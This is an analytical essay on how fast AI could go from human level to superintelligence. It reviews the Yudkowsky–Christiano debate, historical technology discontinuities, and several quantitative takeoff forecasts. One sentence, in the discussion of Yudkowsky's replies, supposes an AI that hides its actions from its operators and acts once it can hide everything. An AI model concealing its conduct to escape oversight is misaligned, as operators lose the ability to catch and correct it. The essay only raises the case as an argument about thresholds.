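AI is easy to copy onto existing chips, which can amplify a jump in ability but can't create one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers at once but changes little because those computers already had a slightly worse one.

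### From Hanson to Christiano

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, describes that debate and its sequel. Hanson expected AI to change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, through many inventions by many people over decades, with no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra compute and the AI's own abilities would carry it to superintelligence in between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started counting. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. That looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, but his case for gradual change doesn't depend on it.

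In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to reason directly about how much more intelligence a given investment of intelligence would produce, because there were enough historical comparisons to support either side. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky imagines minds that think a million times faster than people. They get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in 20.9 hours. He asks whether they would still take a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips.

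If chips required only thought, they would take 47 seconds. Alexander notes that other inputs would slow them down, much as a shortage of compute for experiments might slow AI researchers. The passage is good evidence that a trend can break, but not that it will break suddenly, because if minds speed up over a decade, progress in chips speeds up over a decade too.

Christiano took over the gradual side of the argument in 2018 with his essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky answered it section by section in 2021, and the two then argued in an online chat, which they published together. Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He expects competition to guarantee this. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost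 certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it, because that AI would have earned six months of enormous profits.

Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the effect. For example, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Some thresholds also depend on the AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does will hold back because it expects its operators to catch it, but one that can hide everything may act.

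Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would identify the right approach in advance. The Wright brothers received very little of the money that went into travelling machines, and about fifteen people built AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, while companies were spending billions on other software. Christiano thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory entered a field of individual programmers, and that even this jump was worth only a few years of progress. He didn't expect a similar jump in an industry that had already spent trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Spending has since grown very quickly, but by less than tenfold in a year.

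Christiano estimated that Nvidia charged ten times what its chips cost, and Yudkowsky asked how it could do so if rivals closed gaps so well. Christiano predicted that the markup wouldn't last, but five years later Nvidia's margins are still relatively high, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia is only one company, but its case counts against the idea that a large profit soon attracts an equally good competitor.

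In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a team puts together the pieces of general intelligence, then uses 100 times as many GPUs to build a brain 100 times larger. A leading developer could hardly do this, because at the end of 2025 a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would have occupied every AI chip in the world for three months. But a team whose first success ran on a few hundred chips could rent 100 times as many. The scenario is therefore much more plausible if the crucial idea first works at a small scale.

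### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. According to Alexander, chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed little, but the second came with language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft.

Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or inventing technology, so a small change that might have made them far better at both was never selected for. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to hire a sales department, then sees sales go from nothing to millions overnight when it hires one. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find easy improvements early, leaving fewer to arrive all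 at once.

Yudkowsky answered that the example is evidence about what can be built, whatever evolution was selecting for. The abilities that people evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another were enough to build nuclear plants. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so a small change in design must be able to bring competence in many fields.

That is a good argument that such designs exist, but a weaker one that AI developers will find them suddenly. AI Impacts also questions whether the jump happened inside individual brains. People may owe much of their success to language, which lets each generation build on what others have learned. Current AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may already have much of this benefit.

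Even if the comparison is fair and there was no jump, the equivalent progress in AI could still be worryingly fast. The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and the same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Alexander, who makes this calculation, calls the comparison very forced.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where a tiny change can make an enormous difference to output. Each fission causes k more on average. If k is 0.999, one fission leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.001, one fission grows to about 22,000 per round after 10,000 rounds, and the number keeps rising. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre version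 might come only a month or an hour earlier.

The nearest equivalent of k in AI research is r, the returns to research effort, which also has its threshold at 1. But crossing that threshold need not feel sudden. If β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take 53 months when r is 0.95 and 39 months when it is 1.05. The difference grows later, but progress does not jump as r passes 1. A nuclear pile seems to jump because each round of fission takes a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a round of AI research takes weeks or months. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that the comparison is with a chain reaction much faster than the people who start it. The pile is therefore a good model for AI only if rounds of improvement become very short.

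Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, wrote that piece to distinguish the nuclear pile from another nuclear jump, the one in explosive power. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The physics of critical mass explains very little of this jump, because nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after fission was discovered in 1938. Even if bombs had improved gradually from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The jump came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

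People disagree about how sudden an advance the atomic bomb was. A writer in the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the progress needed for the bomb included making enough uranium and plutonium. Another replies that this sort of analysis can make any jump look gradual, because the analyst chooses the period and the measure.

The atomic bomb was also a jump in ability with no clear jump in value for money. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, though its evidence was weak. The first AGI could likewise have unprecedented abilities but be too expensive for ordinary work.

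### How often technologies have jumped

The nuclear case was part of AI Impacts' search through the history of technology, which continued until 2020. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units after rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be well outside it.

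| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. A given trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

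The true rates are probably lower, because AI Impacts picked technologies it thought might have jumped. Another count, discussed under *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If closer study confirmed only a third of those, the share would be 8%.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that nobody was measuring. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners a few years later. Aeroplanes then improved steadily without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. The first to cross, in 1919, was about four times as fast as any ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, adds that someone watching rockets could have predicted the missile's jump. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to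 cross the ocean, so the first to do so was certain to be much faster than any aeroplane of the time.

Jumps were far more common in individual features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the 22 other trends averaged 0.7. This gives Christiano some support, since AI developers compete on overall usefulness. The two AI trends, in chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress. But in 14 of the 15 trends where the pace of progress changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. This pattern suggests that if AI did jump, faster progress might follow, though Grace says the pattern needs checking.

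The counts also depend on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was already accelerating, as it seemed to be. AI progress has accelerated too, so the same gain could count as a jump or as a continuation of the trend.

AI Impacts isn't convinced by any of the arguments that AGI is more likely than other technologies to jump, though it considers the question open.

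### Odds and predictions

According to Alexander, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, meaning that world output doubles in one year without having already doubled over four years. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, using the same definition, put the chance of a slow takeoff at 69%, about four points lower than before the debate. In an informal survey, where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 strong agreement with Yudkowsky, the median response rose from 5 to 7.

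Yudkowsky gave no percentage in the 2021 exchange, but called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first.

Smooth progress can also be very fast. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 15% chance that AI will go from readily automating a fifth of economic tasks to all of them in under a year, even without any jump in ability. It gives about a 60% chance that this will take under five years.

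Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because Yudkowsky also expected things to look fairly normal until the end. Months later they found one, about whether AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and Alexander suggested treating a win as slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. A Google DeepMind system had come within a point of gold the year before, so the result is better evidence of fast progress than of a jump.

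The AI industry has grown more as Christiano expected than as Yudkowsky did. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and gradually improve, and that investment would reach trillions of dollars before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, since he expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from earning so much. By 2026 total investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. But Christiano underestimated the speed. He guessed that revenue from OpenAI's coding model Codex might start at under $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most about $320 million after five years. Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 was running at about 200 times that.

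### Smooth indexes and sudden scores

Overall measures of AI ability have also risen fairly steadily. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, the best score on its Capabilities Index was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. Progress almost doubled in speed in 2024 and has since continued at around 15 points a year. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took thirteen months, which is close to that rate.

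Scores on single tests can rise far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in early September.

Much of this abruptness comes from the scale. Any percentage score has to rise slowly near 0, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100. If we treat the scores as chances of success, the odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. The odds roughly tripled every month. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but they fit steady improvement at least as well as a sudden breakthrough.

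Another result from the same test looks more like a jump. The same Astra model scored 63% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. If similar changes could make AI much better at valuable work, developers could apply them on every chip already running the model, without a new training run.

An index can also rise smoothly while the abilities people care about change abruptly. In the comments that Alexander collected, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well language models predict text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used that trend to predict when the models would become useful. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to cite a smooth trend in one thing and then promise smooth change in another. Christiano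 answered that he was happy to predict jobs, revenue or any benchmark instead, and invited Yudkowsky to name a better measure.

Christiano's offer is fair, and the growth of AI revenue has supported his view so far. But neither revenue nor a general index is likely to show when AI will acquire a particular dangerous ability. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

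### A brain-like design that needs little hardware

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that the jump will come from a different kind of AI than language models, which he doesn't expect to reach superintelligence. He takes the human brain as evidence that a fairly simple learning method can master science and technology, and he thinks researchers haven't found that method yet. He guesses that once they have a version that does anything impressive, superintelligence will take only about 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

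Byrnes also expects such an AI to need very little compute. If a copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure Epoch AI used for the brain, it can run on a single H100. The chips in operation at the end of 2025 could then run 16 million copies at human speed. Companies would have built this overhang for language models, without knowing that a better use for it was coming.

Byrnes disputes Christiano's claim that a worse version would come first and already be valuable. He argues that language models are useful early because they imitate what people have written. An AI that has to work things out for itself would, in his view, be of little use until it was good at doing so, and by then most of the research would be finished.

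There are several reasons to doubt this account. Many researchers have looked for alternatives to language models, including some inspired by the brain, and none has produced a serious rival. This is only moderate evidence, since a crucial idea can go unfunded for years. Language models might also find the new method themselves, or reach AGI without it. The new AI would then arrive in a world that older AI had already changed, so the transition would be less abrupt.

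Testing could also take longer than Byrnes's estimate suggests. A person needs about twenty years to become an expert. If a brain-like AI needed as much experience, each full trial would take over two months even at 100 times human speed, and researchers would probably need many trials. They could run these in parallel if compute were cheap, but would still have to wait for one round's results before designing the next.

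The Transformer suggests another way a major invention can arrive without a jump in ability. If Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are right that its advantage grew with scale, developers gained most of the benefit gradually, as they trained larger models. A brain-like method might follow the same course. But if it already performed at its best on a few chips, as Byrnes expects, the gain would not be spread over a series of larger models.

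The smooth rise of Epoch's index is only weak evidence against him. It does suggest that a substantial change in the industry's current methods can happen without a jump, because reasoning models seem to have sped up progress in 2024 without suddenly lifting the index far above its old level. But the trend in the best scores follows the leading systems, which for years have been large language models, so it would not show a new method that was still far behind.

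Suppose the best AI doubles in quality every year, while a new method starts out a thousand times worse but improves tenfold a year. The new method overtakes the best AI after a little more than four years. Until then, a chart of the best AI shows only steady doubling, so nobody would see the new method catching up unless they were measuring it separately.

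## What forecasters predict and which assumptions divide them

Few published forecasts of takeoff allow for an invention like the one Byrnes expects. Most extend recent trends in software, chips and the use of AI in research, and their medians still range from about one year to more than three. Some of that spread arises because the forecasters measure different stretches of progress. Much of the rest comes from different assumptions about what AI researchers can achieve with a limited number of chips.

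### A century of research in a year

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the calculation behind it. The calculation starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best programmer but much faster, and assumes that it arrives in March 2027. It ends with a superintelligence that outperforms the best human professionals at every cognitive task, by a wider margin than those professionals outperform typical ones.

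For each stage in between, they estimate how long people would need without AI's help and with no increase in computing power. They then divide that time by how much AI speeds up the research.

| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
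| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

In the middle stage, for example, the speed-up averages about 64 times if it rises by a constant percentage at each step, which reduces 19 years to 0.3 years. The three results add up to about nine months. The median for all three stages together is longer, at thirteen months, because each stage could take far longer than its median.

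The speed-ups are mostly guesses. To get the 25-fold speed-up, Kokotajlo and Lifland began with an informal poll of six AI safety researchers on how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their normal pace. They lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time, so they make about 7 times as much progress. Having 30 times as many of them multiplies progress by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered the result to 26 because the copies would share the same blind spots. They also tried multiplying the gains from many separate improvements, but rejected the result, 417, as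 too high.

The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The forecast therefore gives at least a 10% chance that software progress stalls for the rest of the century if training compute stays fixed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland include the compute needed to run the AI in their definition of takeoff's starting point. An AI counts as a superhuman coder only if 5% of the company's compute can run 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. If the first AI with the right skills needed 30 times too much compute to qualify, and better software cut that requirement threefold a year, it would take about three years to qualify on the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland would count those years as a delay before takeoff, even though the AI could already be doing a lot of research.

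These forecasters also expect the hardware cost of running powerful AI to stay low. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed.

### A slower forecast from the same group

In December 2025 the group replaced this calculation with a new simulation, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from METR's time horizon, the length of coding task (measured by how long people take) that AI can complete at a given success rate. It extends the trend in time horizons to predict when there will be an "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff. The next milestone, after which AI can do all the research, is an AI that matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from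 them, a skill the group calls research taste.

Taste matters so much in this model because AI coders soon run short of compute for experiments. Whether better taste can sustain an explosion by itself depends on how quickly AI's taste improves and ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings it can't, since each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in *AI 2027* each took about 30% less time than the one before. Most of the change comes from the group's lower estimate of how fast AI acquires taste, based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other skills.

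Lifland's settings are uncertain enough that the doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. Takeoff can also be fast when they don't, because the company's compute keeps growing in the new model. The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence comes within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance that it comes within three years. Lifland's overall estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with plenty of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments.

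The group has since changed its dates more than its view of takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that the time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half.

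In its second update of 2026, the AI Futures Project added a simpler way to predict when the automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The resulting date is close to those from the methods based on time horizons and company revenue. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods.

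The second update also made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The model now simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Lifland and Kokotajlo still expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts.

### How much progress fits into a year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden ask how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year, so they don't need to define superintelligence. They start with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute fixed and assume that half of recent progress came from software, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress at its usual pace.

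Their simulation depends mainly on three inputs:

- The first AI researchers make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and r falls to zero as it gets there.

One forecast gives about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within a single year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. It estimates that six years' worth of progress could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs that think 30 times as fast as people into 30 million superintelligent researchers that think 120 times as fast as people.

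Fixed hardware has a large effect on these results. Davidson and Houlden started with a measured r of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to about 4 to include improvements in AI's ability and gains made after initial training. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would be fixed, and to 1.7 because there would be no larger hardware on which to discover new algorithms. They subtracted another 0.5, leaving 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Each adjustment is a rough judgement, and together they determine whether the median is above or below the threshold of 1.

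The least certain input is how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate this limit partly by listing ways to improve on human learning, such as better teaching material, more practice and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. They lower the top of their range because some of these gains may overlap. If software could improve by only two or three orders of magnitude, the explosion would end after two or three years' worth of progress, however strong the feedback loop was at first.

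### Growth through the wider economy

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), includes the rest of the economy. It combines a compute-based account of AI development with models of how AI automates work and how the economy grows. Investment responds to what AI is worth, but expanding very quickly costs extra. Automation raises output, which can pay for more compute, which allows more automation. This feedback loop is an economy-wide version of the larger, slower one that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

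According to the AI Futures Project, GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. That date doesn't show how long takeoff would last. The AI Futures Project adds that neither GATE nor Davidson's 2023 model is presented as a good model of the period after AI research is fully automated.

Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. The compute and software behind AI have together recently improved by about one order of magnitude a year, so on this view the explosion would yield roughly a year's worth of progress before it faded. Davidson and Houlden allow for 6 to 16 years' worth. If Erdil and Barnett are right, chip supply and economic growth would determine most of what followed.

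### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Start | End | Median time | Running cost | Compute growth | Compute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of them | About 3 years | Counts: there must be enough chips to run AI in every job | Rises with investment and AI's help | Tasks AI can't yet do hold research back |
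| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Low by definition | None for training | 30 times the speed gives 7 times the progress |
| AI Futures Project, with Lifland's settings | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Over 3 years in the model, under 3 in his judgement | Low enough to replace all the coders | Continues, more slowly | Strong, unless AI gets much better at choosing experiments |
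| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | None fixed | About 60% chance of 3 years' progress within one | Low by definition | None | Moderate (σ is 1) |
| *GATE* | AI can do 20% of tasks | 100% of them | Date only: AGI in 2034 | Compute limits the supply of AI labour | Depends on investment | Experiments need compute |

The medians in the table can't be averaged because they measure different periods. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, for instance, Davidson's three years end when AI can do all human jobs, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's single year starts and ends with much more capable AI.

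Some pairs of forecasts can be compared fairly. The AI Futures Project's December model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the median in *AI 2027*, with both measured from the superhuman coder. Davidson and Houlden convert the *AI 2027* forecast into their own units and get roughly ten years of progress in thirteen months. Their simulation gives about a 20% chance of anything faster. *AI 2027* and its more cautious critics therefore disagree mainly about how likely such a fast takeoff is, and less about whether it is possible.

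### Why the answers differ

Forecasters disagree most about whether the software loop accelerates when the stock of chips is fixed. In *AI 2027* it clearly does, and Davidson and Houlden think it probably does, at least at first. In the AI Futures Model it usually doesn't if better taste is the only source of progress. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, because a modest change in returns would change whether the loop accelerates in either of the two later models.

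Davidson and Houlden also use different evidence from the AI Futures Project. They rely mostly on how much software efficiency has improved as research effort grew, while the AI Futures Project relies on estimates of how good AI is at choosing experiments. Efficiency is easier to measure, but skill at choosing experiments may be closer to what limits a company with millions of AI researchers and too few chips. Kokotajlo expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more in the near term than new data about the inputs.

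Forecasters also treat retraining differently. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which a company spends some of its software gains on shortening training runs, and no result changed by more than two percentage points. The AI Futures Project simulates the training run itself and gets a noticeably slower takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's version assumes a company can keep shortening training as progress accelerates, which might become difficult when progress is very fast.

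Ord criticises many of these models for assuming that AI improves at a rate proportional to a power of its current quality, A. If that power is even slightly above 1, as in A^1.1, quality becomes infinite in finite time. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log A, quality still grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Existing data could hardly distinguish the two curves. Forecasters avoid the infinity by adding limits, so the choice of curve matters most for the fastest part of takeoff, just before those limits take effect.

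Kokotajlo also questions how his own model treats hardware. In its simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when it starts sooner, partly because settings that make AI more useful to researchers cause takeoff to start earlier and proceed faster. He thinks a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute would have accumulated and the first methods to work would probably waste a lot of it. This is close to Sandberg's argument about late software, and the model doesn't fully capture it.

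### Changing the running cost

Davidson and Houlden publish their equations, so it is possible to work out what happens if the first AI researchers are more expensive. One of the methods they use to estimate the initial speed-up is a simple formula:

initial speed-up = (thinking speed)^0.5 × (copies per researcher)^0.3

The number of AI copies and their speed are both measured relative to the human staff, and the formula gives extra copies less weight than extra speed. With 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, it multiplies 2.8 for the copies by 5.5 for the speed, which gives about 15.

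If each copy took 30 times as much compute to run, and the chips for experiments were unchanged, the company could run one fast copy per researcher instead of 30. The speed-up would then fall from 15 to 5.5. Davidson and Houlden note that if the initial speed-up doubles, the whole explosion happens twice as fast, so here it would take 2.8 times as long.

| First AI researchers | Initial speed-up, from a median of 8 | Time for 3 years of AI progress |
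|---|---|---|
| As Davidson and Houlden assume | 8 | 9 months |
| 30 times the running cost, with fewer copies | 2.9 | 25 months |
| 30 times the running cost, with slower copies | 1.5 | 4 years |

The times assume that the pace stays at its initial level, which is roughly right if r is close to 1. A thirtyfold rise in running cost delays the same progress by 16 months if the company responds by running fewer copies, and by more than three years if it responds by running them more slowly. The company would presumably choose fewer copies, unless the hardware prevented the AI from thinking quickly.

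The effect would be smaller if chips for experiments limited progress more than Davidson and Houlden assume, and larger if the company had to take chips from experiments to run its AI.

In the successor to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project found that including compute for experiments delayed the superhuman coder in the median trajectory by about a year, and that assuming slower growth in compute and staff delayed it by about another year. Davidson's 2023 model shifted further in the other direction. It originally put AGI around 2040. Updating it for the faster growth in compute and software since then gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

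An assumption unrelated to hardware can matter even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that one input could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 inputs instead of 33, which makes it easier to see where a result comes from, though a simple model can leave out something important.

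### Forecasts of dates

Many well-known predictions concern only when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, and the 69-year gap seems to come largely from how the survey worded them, so it is not a forecast of takeoff speed. A combination of prediction markets gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

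Extrapolating revenue likewise gives a rough guide to when AI might be doing most work, but doesn't show whether AI would go from human level to superintelligence in a month or a decade. If the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and their revenue kept growing 4.1-fold a year, they would earn $100 trillion a year, about as much as the world economy produces today, around the end of 2031.

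### How the early predictions did

*AI 2027* made predictions concrete enough to compare with events. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was going about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Its second update raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the group had dropped some older predictions in between.

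The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", matches events well. Its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was also close, since a later analysis puts the gap at about seven. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but this has not happened. The leading American companies seem less secure against intruders than the scenario assumed. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although the group suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

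The AI Futures Project graded its own work, and some of the grades depend on its own estimates of things companies don't publish. Even so, few forecasters make predictions this specific, and being roughly right about the speed of progress in coding is a success.

The predictions graded so far are much weaker evidence about takeoff, because they cover the period before the superhuman coder, when people still do most of the research. The scenario's thirteen-month takeoff would last about seventeen months at 75% of its pace, but there is no good reason to apply the same percentage. The length of takeoff depends on whether AI can make research 25, 250 and eventually 2,000 times as fast, and nobody has yet observed speed-ups anywhere near that size.

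The graded measure most closely related to takeoff is how much AI already speeds up AI research. It is much further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than most of the other measures, partly because the group now thinks AI was helping less when the scenario began than it believed at the time. METR estimated in November that AI ability at Anthropic was improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which suggests that this help has become substantial. But in *AI 2027*, takeoff begins only after a fivefold speed-up in software research.

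## Whether building sooner or pausing changes takeoff speed

Companies and governments can change when AGI arrives by hurrying or pausing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a reason to hurry in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang" if AGI arrived sooner.

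Sandberg had similarly argued that takeoff would be faster if AGI were finished later, because the world's stock of AI chips grows every year and the AGI would have more of them to run on. On this argument, developers should build AGI while chips are still scarce, so that people have more time to respond.

In Davidson's simulations, takeoff tends to be fast when AGI arrives early, but AGI arrives early in those simulations because it is easy to build. Altman's claim is about developers building AGI sooner when it is just as hard to build as before.

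More chips would probably mean a faster takeoff. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute would make a software-driven intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The case for building sooner also depends on two weaker assumptions: that chips pile up whatever AI developers do, and that time during takeoff is worth much more than time before it.

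### Whether chips would keep accumulating

Chips used to improve without demand from AI. Nvidia designed its graphics chips for video games, and AI researchers later found that they were the best hardware for training neural networks. If those researchers had stopped work in 2010, gamers would have kept paying for better chips.

Growth in AI hardware now depends heavily on what investors expect AI to earn. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026), while performance per dollar has been growing only about 1.5-fold a year, so much of the growth came from higher spending. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects investors to proceed in steps, buying some compute and seeing what the resulting products earn before deciding whether to buy more. A long pause in training would leave investors without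 new products to judge by.

Even so, a pause would remove only part of the demand. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and they could keep selling the models they already had. Chips already on order would also keep arriving, perhaps for a year or more. The stock of chips would probably still grow, but more slowly than it does now.

If AI revenue funds chip purchases, building AI sooner also increases the stock of chips. Better models bring in more revenue, and developers spend much of it on hardware. If racing led a company to reach AGI two years sooner, far more chips could be available then than there would have been on the same date without the race.

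### OpenAI's own chip plans

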